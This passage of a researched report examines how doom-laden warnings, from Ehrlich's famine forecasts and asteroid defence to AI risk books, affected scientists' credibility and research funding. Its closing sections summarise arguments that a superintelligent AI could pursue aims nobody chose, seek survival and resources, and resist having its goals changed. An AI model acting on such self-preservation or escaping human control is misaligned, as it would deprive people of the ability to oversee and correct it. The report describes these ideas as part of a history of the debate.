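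With the help of two colleagues, Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered the amount of each metal that $200 would buy in 1980, or $1,000 worth in all. If the basket cost more than that in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

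In *Luck or skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) tested how much this result depended on the decade by repeating the bet with metal prices for all 99 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for his side, and 1998 to 2008 was the best. Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky.

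Their percentage overstates the strength of Ehrlich's case. The periods overlap, so one boom in metal prices can count in his favour several times, and the data end during a boom. An earlier analysis that they cite used separate decades and found that Simon would have won five of the ten in the twentieth century, and also a bet on the whole century. Metal prices also depend on wars, recessions and cartels, so neither man could have proved much about scarcity with one basket of metals over ten years.

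The bet had even less to do with famine. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a second bet, but he refused because he wanted to bet on "measures of actual welfare, rather than intermediate conditions". He suggested measures such as life expectancy, death rates and food supply. Bet On It's *Truth Serum* quotes a later study that found Simon would clearly have won on such measures. These measures come closer than metal prices to testing *The Population Bomb*, because the book forecast deaths.

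### Who lost credibility

Ehrlich's failed forecast did little visible damage to his scientific career. In 1990, the year he lost the bet, he shared the Crafoord Prize, a leading award in ecology. The Royal Society's *Professor Paul Ehrlich ForMemRS* credits him and Peter Raven with the concept of coevolution, in which two species shape each other's evolution, and the society made him a foreign member despite what it calls a "controversial book". When he died in March 2026, his university called him "a giant in his field" in *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, 2026). These honours recognise his biology and don't show that other ecologists believed his forecasts, but they do suggest that ecologists could separate his research from his bestseller.

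There is little direct evidence on whether Ehrlich's warnings affected the credibility of demography, the study of human populations. Ehrlich was not a demographer, and his worst mistake concerned food. The world's population kept growing, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to more than 8 billion today, so his failed predictions of famine gave people little reason to doubt demographers' counts and projections.

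The failure has been most useful to people who doubt other environmental warnings. Kiel and colleagues found the wager in most textbooks on environmental economics and in many opinion articles against environmental regulation, where some writers treated it as proof that scarcity does not matter. Anne Ehrlich and a co-author complained in the Los Angeles Times that people were in denial about overpopulation. A writer for the Hoover Institution, a conservative research centre at Stanford, answered that forty years of "apocalyptic tales" had given them good reason to be. Many such critics would probably have opposed regulation anyway, but the failed forecast gave them a simple example to use against scientists who had no part in it.

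The book may also have done harm unrelated to credibility, since officials can believe a mistaken warning and act on it. Dorling (2026) writes in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies in some parts of the world.

### Asteroids before Hollywood

Astronomers were studying the danger from asteroids long before the 1998 films. Chapman (1998), an astronomer who took part in much of this work, recalls in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that NASA held a workshop on the danger in 1981. The workshop's report was never published, mainly because the chairman, geologist Gene Shoemaker, was too busy to finish it. In 1990 a congressional committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and deflect or destroy them.

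The study on finding asteroids led to a proposal in 1992 for six new telescopes, at a cost of $50 million plus about $10 million a year. The study on deflecting them was more controversial. Its organisers brought astronomers together with weapons designers at Los Alamos and kept reporters out. Edward Teller, who had opposed Sagan over nuclear winter, took part and wanted to practise by deflecting a real asteroid with a nuclear bomb. Newspapers suggested that the weapons designers were looking for a new enemy after the Cold War. Sagan warned that a "madman" could use the same technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The subject already had what astronomers called the "giggle factor", and NASA sent Congress only brief reports.

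In July 1994 fragments of Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see through small telescopes. Before the last fragment struck, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker's committee produced a cheaper plan in 1995, costing about $60 million in all, but NASA told Congress it could not afford to start.

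NASA's interest grew again in 1997, when its managers and advisers began to treat impacts as part of the agency's purpose. By May 1998 its strategic plan for space science included a ten-year goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, but did not yet provide money for the search.

On 11 March 1998 an astronomer announced that a mile-wide asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028. Other astronomers ruled this out the next day. The observations they needed had been on the internet for more than two months, but nobody had examined them closely. Newspapers mocked the mistake, but the astronomers corrected it much faster than NASA had withdrawn its 1992 warning of an Arctic ozone hole.

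A House subcommittee held a hearing on asteroids on 21 May. *Deep Impact*, about a comet, had opened earlier that month, and *Armageddon*, in which oil drillers blow up an asteroid the size of Texas, followed in July.

### Whether the films brought money

The films reached far more people than the scientific reports had. In a poll published in early 1993, only a quarter of Americans had heard of the danger. Chapman thought few people were still unaware of it after the films, though he had no later poll to confirm this. The Jupiter impacts and several television documentaries had already made the danger more widely known before the films came out.

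NASA's spending changed much less. The figures for the 1990s come from Air Force officer Kiziah's paper *Air Force and NASA Activities To Address The Threat of Asteroid/Comet-Earth Impacts*, the 2002 figure from Spaceflight Now's *Panel*, those for 2009 to 2019 from Dreier's *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (2019), and the 2022 total from Popular Science's *It's not sci-fi*.

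| Fiscal year | NASA spending on asteroid searches and defence |
|---|---:|
| 1994–97 | about $1 million a year |
| 1998 | about $1.8 million |
| 1999 | about $3.5 million |
| 2002 | about $4 million |
| 2009 | $3.7 million |
| 2012 | $20.4 million |
| 2014 | $40.5 million |
| 2019 | $157 million |
| 2022 | about $150 million |

The budget roughly doubled between 1998 and 1999, but NASA had chosen both the goal and the extra money before most people could have seen either film. At the May hearing, Carl Pilcher, who ran NASA's exploration of the solar system, testified that the agency had already doubled the budget, to $3 million. *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for less than two weeks, and *Armageddon* had not opened. *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids* (Chapman, 1998), testimony given the same day, also mentioned recent press reports of an increase.

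People who know the field disagree about what pushed NASA to act. In *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program*, an official history, Landis, Johnson and Fast credit the Jupiter impacts with "significant impetus". Tom Gehrels, who founded an asteroid search in Arizona, said in Phoenix New Times' *Eclipsed* that he could not tell whether the films had changed anything, and he thought the XF11 scare had made a stronger impression in Washington. If he was right, a false alarm helped the field. Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids* says that the films "arguably helped convince some members of Congress" to require the survey. Advance publicity for the films may have made the hearing more attractive to politicians, but the order of events suggests that the Jupiter impacts and the XF11 scare mattered more.

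The films' popularity did not bring steady growth in funding. In 2002 Congressman Anthony Weiner argued that a country that could spend $100 million on a summer film could afford to protect itself from real asteroids, as TerraDaily reported. NASA's head of space science replied that a wider search was "premature". In 2005 Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but provided no money for the work. AFP's *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact* (2007) reported that a NASA official had told lawmakers the agency could not do more with its "constrained resources".

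Spending rose sharply only after 2010, which Dreier attributes to more ordinary politics. The Obama administration planned to send astronauts to an asteroid, so NASA needed to find suitable ones. In a 2010 report, the National Research Council had also argued for a larger search. Later, Congress began funding DART, a spacecraft that NASA crashed into a harmless asteroid in 2022 to change its path. Dreier suspects that legislators were keen on the mission partly because the Maryland laboratory managing it was running out of planetary projects. DART alone accounted for $98 million of the 2019 budget.

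Funding has not been secure since then. For fiscal 2023 the White House requested about $50 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find smaller asteroids, although NASA had expected to need $170 million. A House committee provided enough to prevent the worst delays, according to the National Space Society's *The Urgently Needed NEO Surveyor Spacecraft to Detect Dangerous Asteroids*. At a 2025 hearing described in the Space Foundation's *U.S. House Committee on Science, Space and Technology Space and Aeronautics Subcommittee*, witnesses again asked Congress to fund NASA's asteroid work properly, while the Trump administration was proposing large cuts to the agency. NASA plans to launch the telescope in 2027.

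### Why few people objected

Unlike warnings about CFCs, warnings about asteroids did not threaten any company's product. Searching for asteroids cost the public only a few million dollars a year and did not require anyone to give up a chemical, a weapon or a way of farming.

Astronomers could also describe the danger in numbers that were easy to check. Gehrels estimated that an asteroid about a kilometre wide hits the Earth once every 330,000 years. Over a life of 66 years, the chance of such an impact is 66 ÷ 330,000, or 1 in 5,000. If such an impact killed a quarter of humanity, each person's lifetime risk of dying in one would be 1 in 20,000. Chapman gave Congress the same figure, which was also his figure for the risk of dying in an airliner crash.

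Searching for asteroids makes the estimate of their risk more certain. In 1998 Chapman told Congress that about 2,000 asteroids more than a kilometre wide could threaten the Earth, and that astronomers had charted 245 of them. Astronomers who know an asteroid's orbit well enough can calculate whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades. If they tracked 90% of the 2,000 and found them all harmless, the remaining risk from such asteroids would fall to about a tenth of its original level. By 2002 they had found 603 and reduced their estimate of the total to about 1,000. They reached the 90% goal at the end of 2010, two years late, and none of the asteroids they found was on course to hit the Earth. Nuclear winter researchers have no comparable way to settle their dispute, because they cannot run an experiment that burns a city and measures the smoke.

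The field still had critics, but most of them were competing for money or not interested. Other planetary astronomers complained that the search took grants meant for basic research. Kiziah found that senior managers at NASA and the Air Force disliked the phrase "NEO threat" (NEO stands for near-Earth object) and justified their programmes on other grounds. The fiercest argument was over Teller's bombs, which would have cost far more than telescopes and might have broken treaties on weapons in space.

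## Experiments on alarming messages and trust in scientists

Experiments can compare the same warning with and without publicity, which history rarely allows. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in the answers probably comes from the message. Most of these experiments measure a scientist's credibility with the general public a few minutes after people read the message.

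### Recommending a policy

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested the common fear that scientists lose public trust when they recommend policies, publishing the results in 2017. As Jacobs describes in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, they recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,235 Americans online. Participants read a short biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist or television meteorologist, and then one of six Facebook posts. The plainest post stated that carbon dioxide in the air had passed 400 parts per million. Three others described the risks of climate change, weighed up two policies, or urged action without saying what kind. Of the last two, one called for limits on power plant emissions and the other for more nuclear power plants.

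Only the post about nuclear power lowered Wilson's credibility, and only slightly, according to Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests*. Trust in climate scientists as a group hardly changed. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, and Kotcher's team suspected that some readers thought Wilson was using climate change as an excuse to promote nuclear plants.

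One of the researchers explained the experiment's limits in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* Participants saw a post promoting an interview, not the interview itself. They rated all the posts as more scientific than political, so the experiment did not test partisan statements. Conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he recommended anything. Unlike Rowland, Wilson had no opponents.

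Several of the same researchers then tested whether which policy a scientist recommended mattered more than recommending one at all. For *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) surveyed 2,453 American adults in late 2015. Each read a newspaper opinion article by Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some articles only described the danger. Others also proposed a law to warn the public, or a more controversial law to regulate the problem. For flu, the mild proposal was to put up signs about hand-washing, and the controversial one was to require every American to get a yearly flu shot.

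The table gives the change in Wilson's credibility, on an eight-point scale, compared with an article that only described the danger.

| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Climate change | +0.29 | +0.01 |

Only the four largest differences were statistically significant, and three of them were gains. The fourth, a loss over compulsory flu shots, was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's answers vary. A programming error gave the credibility scale eight buttons but only seven numbers, though this affected every group alike.

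Readers' opinions of Wilson's motives explained part of these effects, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or to persuade it. Beall and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which a persuasive message raised trust among people who expected climate scientists to persuade, and lowered it among people who expected them only to inform. If this holds more widely, a field that has promised the public neutral facts risks losing more trust when one of its members starts to campaign.

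### Taking a party's side

Before the 2020 US presidential election, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how this affected trust in the journal. In an online survey of 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021, half read a summary of the endorsement and half read about *Nature*'s new visual design. Zhang analysed the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

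Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. Both effects were much larger than those in the Wilson experiments. Biden supporters' trust in its knowledge rose by only 0.11, and their trust in its impartiality did not change significantly. Across both groups, trust in *Nature*'s knowledge fell by about 0.27 standard deviations, even though Biden supporters were overrepresented in the sample.

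When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, about 23% of the Trump supporters who had seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 37% of those who had not. Seeing the endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general by 0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations. The endorsement reduced trust in *Nature* but had almost no effect on what anyone thought of Biden or Trump.

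Zhang's result may differ from Kotcher's because readers learn from an endorsement which side a source is on. People who can't check a source's quality may judge the source by whether it agrees with them. Zhang's data fit this account, because trust fell two to three times as much among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure *Nature* had made one. If the message had only reminded people of a political quarrel, trust should have fallen about equally in both groups.

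Limiting power plant emissions may also be a partisan issue, but Wilson's readers could agree with him and still support their candidate. Zhang places the two experiments on a scale of advocacy proposed by the researcher Simon Donner, which ranks recommending a policy below telling people how to bring it about. Telling people to vote for a particular candidate is near the top of the scale.

A survey taken just before and after the 2017 March for Science also suggests that reactions depend on political affiliation. Liberals' attitudes towards scientists improved while conservatives' worsened, although the marchers endorsed no candidate.

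Zhang's experiment also used a real, famous journal, whereas Kotcher's, seven years earlier, used an invented scientist. A less prominent journal might do less damage to trust in scientists generally. Zhang did not test criticism of Trump without an endorsement of Biden, so we cannot tell how much of the loss of trust came from naming a candidate. He also questioned people only once, and the effect may have faded.

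Surveys give a more favourable picture of scientists' involvement in politics. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* reports a survey of 71,922 people. In most countries, most respondents trusted scientists and wanted them to be more involved in policymaking. However, in one American survey, 67% of Democrats but only 35% of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates. People may also welcome such involvement in general but object when a scientist opposes their side.

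### Joining a protest

Two recent studies reached different conclusions about whether scientists lose credibility by protesting. In one, *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) gave 2,856 Americans a story about a climate protest, either a legal march or civil disobedience. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed or joined the protest, and others mentioned no scientist. Readers found scientists who joined no less credible than those who only endorsed the protest, and trust in environmental scientists as a group did not fall. But a scientist's involvement did not make readers more supportive of the activists or more opposed to oil and gas drilling.

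*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) found in two experiments that activism slightly reduced scientists' credibility. The first, with 491 Americans, compared a scientist who attended rallies with one who gave public lectures. Participants thought the activist was slightly less competent and more hypocritical, but equally persuasive. The loss in credibility was about 0.15 standard deviations. The second, with 636 people, compared a scientist who engaged in civil disobedience with one who only taught and did research. The activist again seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and participants also trusted the scientist's field less.

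The findings may conflict because the studies used different comparisons. Dablander and colleagues compared a protesting scientist with one who had already endorsed the protest, while Thürmer's team used scientists with no link to activism. Participants in Thürmer's experiments also read about both scientists, which made the contrast obvious. In the first experiment, the activist added that there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world", and some participants may have objected to that remark more than to the rallies.

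### Disaster films

People choose which films to watch, so it is hard to tell whether a film changed its viewers or attracted people who were already worried. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack, gave researchers an unusual chance to find out because so many Americans watched it on one night. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University telephoned people just before and just after the broadcast and found hardly any change in their opinions on nuclear policy.

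In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) list *The Day After* among films that made an issue more prominent and mobilised the public, citing a later audience study. Both accounts could be right, because a film can make people think more about nuclear war without changing their minds about weapons. They suggest that the film affected its audience because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, but they did not test this explanation.

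*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows climate change causing a sudden ice age. In American surveys, Anthony Leiserowitz found that people who had seen the film were more worried about global warming and more willing to act on it. But only about one adult in ten had seen it, and national opinion did not shift.

In Britain, Thomas Lowe and colleagues questioned cinema audiences before and after the film. Viewers left more concerned about climate change but less likely to believe that it would cause extreme events, and some had trouble separating the science from the fiction. Both studies measured reactions within weeks of the film's release, so they don't show whether the concern lasted. They also mainly measured attitudes to the danger, not trust in climate scientists.

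### Repeated false alarms

Forecasters have long worried that people who hear too many false alarms will ignore a true one. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington tested this with a game. Players decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Salting cost money, but failing to salt before a freeze cost much more.

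False alarms made players moderately less likely to follow the advice, and reducing false alarms slightly made no significant difference. Players followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

Some evidence also comes from real disasters. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and compared areas with different rates of false alarms. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the false-alarm rate increased expected deaths by 12 to 29%. This is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment because the areas differ in other ways, but the study measured deaths rather than points in a game.

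These results are hard to apply to a danger that would happen only once. People in tornado country hear many warnings, and the correct ones can restore their trust. Nobody can build a record of correct warnings about human extinction, so the public has to judge the people who warn of it by their other forecasts, such as Sagan's forecast about the Kuwait oil fires.

Giving a probability may also help less with extinction than with frost. LeClerc and Joslyn's players could see over many nights whether frost came about 30% of the time when the forecast gave it a 30% chance, but nobody can check a 30% chance of extinction this way. Still, a probability is a less definite claim than a date, and Ehrlich's famine forecasts show how damaging a missed date can be.

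### Warnings about AI

Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none.

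The catastrophic headlines raised people's estimates of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which participants in every group thought more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

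This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of danger, at least right after reading a few headlines. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate every danger as serious, but a legislature has limited time and money. The experiments also did not measure whether people trusted the researchers behind the warnings.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which warnings people find most motivating. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs and children did best and those about extinction did worst overall, though people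 aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of the six themes.

The method forces people to rank messages, so it can't show how well any of them works. A message about extinction could come last and still persuade more people to sign a petition than no message would. Participants also didn't have to sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, so the top-ranked theme may not work best in a real campaign.

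Trippenbach's team attribute the poor result for extinction partly to people's wish to avoid thinking about death, but acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for this. They work for the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want a public movement for AI regulation, so they are interested in finding messages that work. Some of them might have preferred a different result, since they take the risk of extinction seriously.

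Two studies from 2026 suggest that longer warnings can change people's views of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants answered questions, including whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works, before and after reading passages about the technology. Describing AI in human terms made little or no difference to the answers, but a text about its dangers changed them substantially.

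The other study took place at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, though 61% of people did not change their answer.

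The effect depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This could mean that experts are harder to persuade, but ten people are too few to tell.

The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book by Soares called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People may also have felt pressure to agree with him right after his talk, although they answered anonymously. Soares co-wrote the study, so he was measuring the effect of his own talk. Like Hoes and Gilardi, he and his co-author measured belief in the danger, which can rise even if people think less of the person who warned them.

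### How much trust AI scientists have to lose

The best figures on trust in AI scientists come from a survey rather than an experiment. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) surveyed a national panel of American adults. In February 2025, AI scientists scored 2.97 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.56 for scientists in general. Climate scientists had scored 3.62 in late 2023. AI scientists' lowest score was 2.33, on the question about unintended consequences.

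However, party politics has affected views of AI scientists much less than views of climate scientists. On the survey's combined measure, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists was 0.28 points. Zhang's experiment suggests that AI scientists could lose this advantage if the public came to link them with one party.

It is less clear what AI scientists' low score means for people who warn about AI. Respondents rated AI scientists as a single group, so the score doesn't separate people who build the technology from people who study its dangers. A warning might make the second group look more responsible, or confirm the public's suspicion that the whole field is reckless.

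### Funders, colleagues and the long run

Walter and colleagues also found that people who thought AI scientists were credible were more likely to support federal funding for AI research. This is only a correlation, and it concerns voters rather than the officials who award grants. Those officials also respond to budgets, advisers and rival agencies, pressures that an experiment on the public cannot reproduce.

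Experiments on public trust also cannot measure a scientist's standing among colleagues. *Advocacy*, which is based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that other scientists will doubt their ability to produce objective knowledge. Rowland lost influence with officials but kept his standing as a chemist, and a survey of newspaper readers would not have shown either.

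The effects of a famous warning can also take decades to appear. Critics were still blaming Carson for malaria deaths more than forty years after *Silent Spring*. By contrast, Kotcher, Beall and Zhang each had people read one message and questioned them soon afterwards, in a single session.

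## Books and films about AI risk and the growth of alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. According to the British government's AI Security Institute in its announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it also covers avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human control. The field's best-known warning is about loss of control, where a very capable system might pursue aims nobody chose and people might be unable to stop it. Misuse is a different danger, because a system that obeys its user perfectly could still help that user make a weapon. AI already does harm, for example when hiring software discriminates or fake videos mislead voters.

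Two books and a film have brought the warning about losing control of AI to a wide audience: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026). Only Bostrom's book has a well-documented effect on funding.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, used "superintelligence" to mean a system far more intelligent than people in virtually every area. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains that the case for danger combines two claims. The "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not be kind. The "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that machines with very different final goals would benefit from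 many of the same intermediate goals, such as surviving, acquiring resources and keeping their final goals unchanged.

Together, these claims mean that a superintelligence could be dangerous without malice. A colleague of Bostrom's gave the example of a machine told to keep people "safe and happy", which might seal everyone in concrete coffins and drip-feed them heroin.

Bostrom also argued that the change could come quickly. He described the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as the effort that goes into improving it, O, divided by the difficulty of improving it, R:

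dI/dt = O ÷ R

Once a system does most of its own research, the research effort (O) rises with its intelligence (I). If O = cI and the difficulty of improvement (R) stays constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence grows exponentially. But if each improvement is harder than the last, so that R = kI, then dI/dt = c/k, and intelligence grows at a constant rate.

Much of the early criticism concerned this step. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, thought AI might run into a "wall" of growing complexity, and said people could make only "informed guesses" about it. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so a single project was unlikely to outpace the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster. Brundage agreed that the book had not settled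 the matter, and found few concrete proposals in it. But he thought Bostrom had shown that the problem deserved serious research immediately, even if such systems were decades away.

The book reached a large audience for a work of philosophy. University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study the university wrote for a national research assessment, puts sales at more than 250,000 copies in 31 languages. It also gives the book's online reach as more than 7 million people, but this figure matches the combined view counts for Bostrom's TED talk on two websites. Some people will have watched the talk twice, and many will not have opened the book.

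### How the book changed a funder's mind

Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, which gave rise to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls first hearing about AI risk in 2007 from supporters of Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He found the idea interesting, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it, and he assumed that experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to state. In 2012 he published a long critique, arguing that future AI might be a "tool" that people consult rather than an "agent" that acts on its own.

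Karnofsky began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in AI. He gathered that many of their colleagues had no interest in the risks, or avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious, without concrete reasons to dismiss it. Open Philanthropy began a short investigation in January 2014. In June he wrote that the lack of activity was probably a mistake and that, if it was, he hoped to make AI risk a priority.

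*Superintelligence* came out that summer, and Karnofsky calls its publication and reception his "most dramatic update". He thought Bostrom made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". None of the criticism Karnofsky saw from AI researchers relied on his own distinction between tools and agents. In early 2015, a conference on AI safety further convinced him there were no strong hidden objections.

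This is good evidence of influence, because the person who decided on the grants named the book as a reason. He had also stated some of his earlier views publicly, so readers can compare them with his later ones. But he was already leaning towards funding the field, and he also cites progress in deep learning, which made it less likely that people could see how future AI worked. The book probably strengthened and sped up a decision he might have made anyway.

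MIRI had made similar arguments for years with little success. Bostrom's position at Oxford and his careful writing probably led more people to take him seriously, much as Carson's sources helped her after *Silent Spring*.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares argued in September 2025 that nobody can safely build superhuman AI with anything like current methods. Engineers train a modern AI on enormous amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares believe the resulting system will have aims its makers did not choose and cannot reliably detect. They think that a system much more capable than people would pursue those aims at people's expense and win. They therefore want governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI.

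*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history and dataset posted on the forum LessWrong, notes that MIRI turned from technical research to communications and policy in 2024. The book was part of that strategy, so more grants for alignment researchers are not the main measure of its success.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sold well. The publisher's description on Apple Books calls it a New York Times bestseller. Zvi, a strong supporter of the book, reported in his blog post *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached eighth place among non-fiction titles on Apple's store, and second in Britain.

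Reviewers disagreed sharply about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Guardian's non-fiction editor called the book "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow". According to Wikipedia's entry on the book, Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times, and another critic wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had failed to make "an evidence-based scientific case". Publishers Weekly took the warning seriously but found very few opposing views in the book.

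The AI researcher Bart Selman called the book "essential reading" in a comment that Zvi reproduced in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. The comment came from the book's own website, which was unlikely to publish hostile ones. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam responded to the book with a survey by her team at University College London (UCL) and argued that most researchers worry about other things. But the team collected the answers in summer 2024, a year before the book came out, so the survey doesn't measure what researchers thought of it.

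People who fear loss of control also disagree about whether such a blunt book helps them. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes one group that thinks cautious language keeps it on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public distrusts carefully tested messages and might respond to a plain one. Both sides say what they believe, and each thinks its own approach is also better publicity. The cautious group is closer to the scientists of the 1970s who wanted "neither complacency nor panic".

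### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance Film Festival and opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. On its page for the film, the distributor Focus Features describes the story of a father-to-be trying to understand what is happening with AI. The film examines both what AI could achieve and what could go wrong, and its title combines "apocalypse" with "optimist".

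The film site 25thframe lists the cast of *The AI Doc* as including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that build the technology; Bengio, who was sceptical of Bostrom in 2015 but now warns about AI; and Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. With such a mixed cast, the film is harder to dismiss as one group's propaganda, but it also makes a less definite claim than the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

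Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, wrote that people should talk about the use of AI more often. This is a film critic's view of the subject's importance, and is not evidence of whether AI researchers thought the film was accurate. A documentary in cinemas is also unlikely to draw nearly as large an audience as *The Day After* did.

### Ten million dollars in 2015

In January 2015 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for a grant programme. He had already recommended *Superintelligence* in public, but the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes him giving a different reason for the donation: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important".

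Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute listed the book among the efforts that had led to this moment. The institute had an interest in saying so, and Brundage reports that a centre led by Bostrom was to receive $1.5 million of Musk's money. The book may well have influenced both Musk and the researchers who signed the letter. But Musk cited support from experts as his reason for donating, which suggests that a warning may need expert backing before a donor acts on it.

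Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the programme. According to the University of Oxford's case study, Open Philanthropy had committed almost $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI by October 2020. About a quarter of that was a $30 million grant in 2017 to OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT. So money that a warning had helped to raise also supported a company that was speeding up the development of AI.

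### ChatGPT and government money

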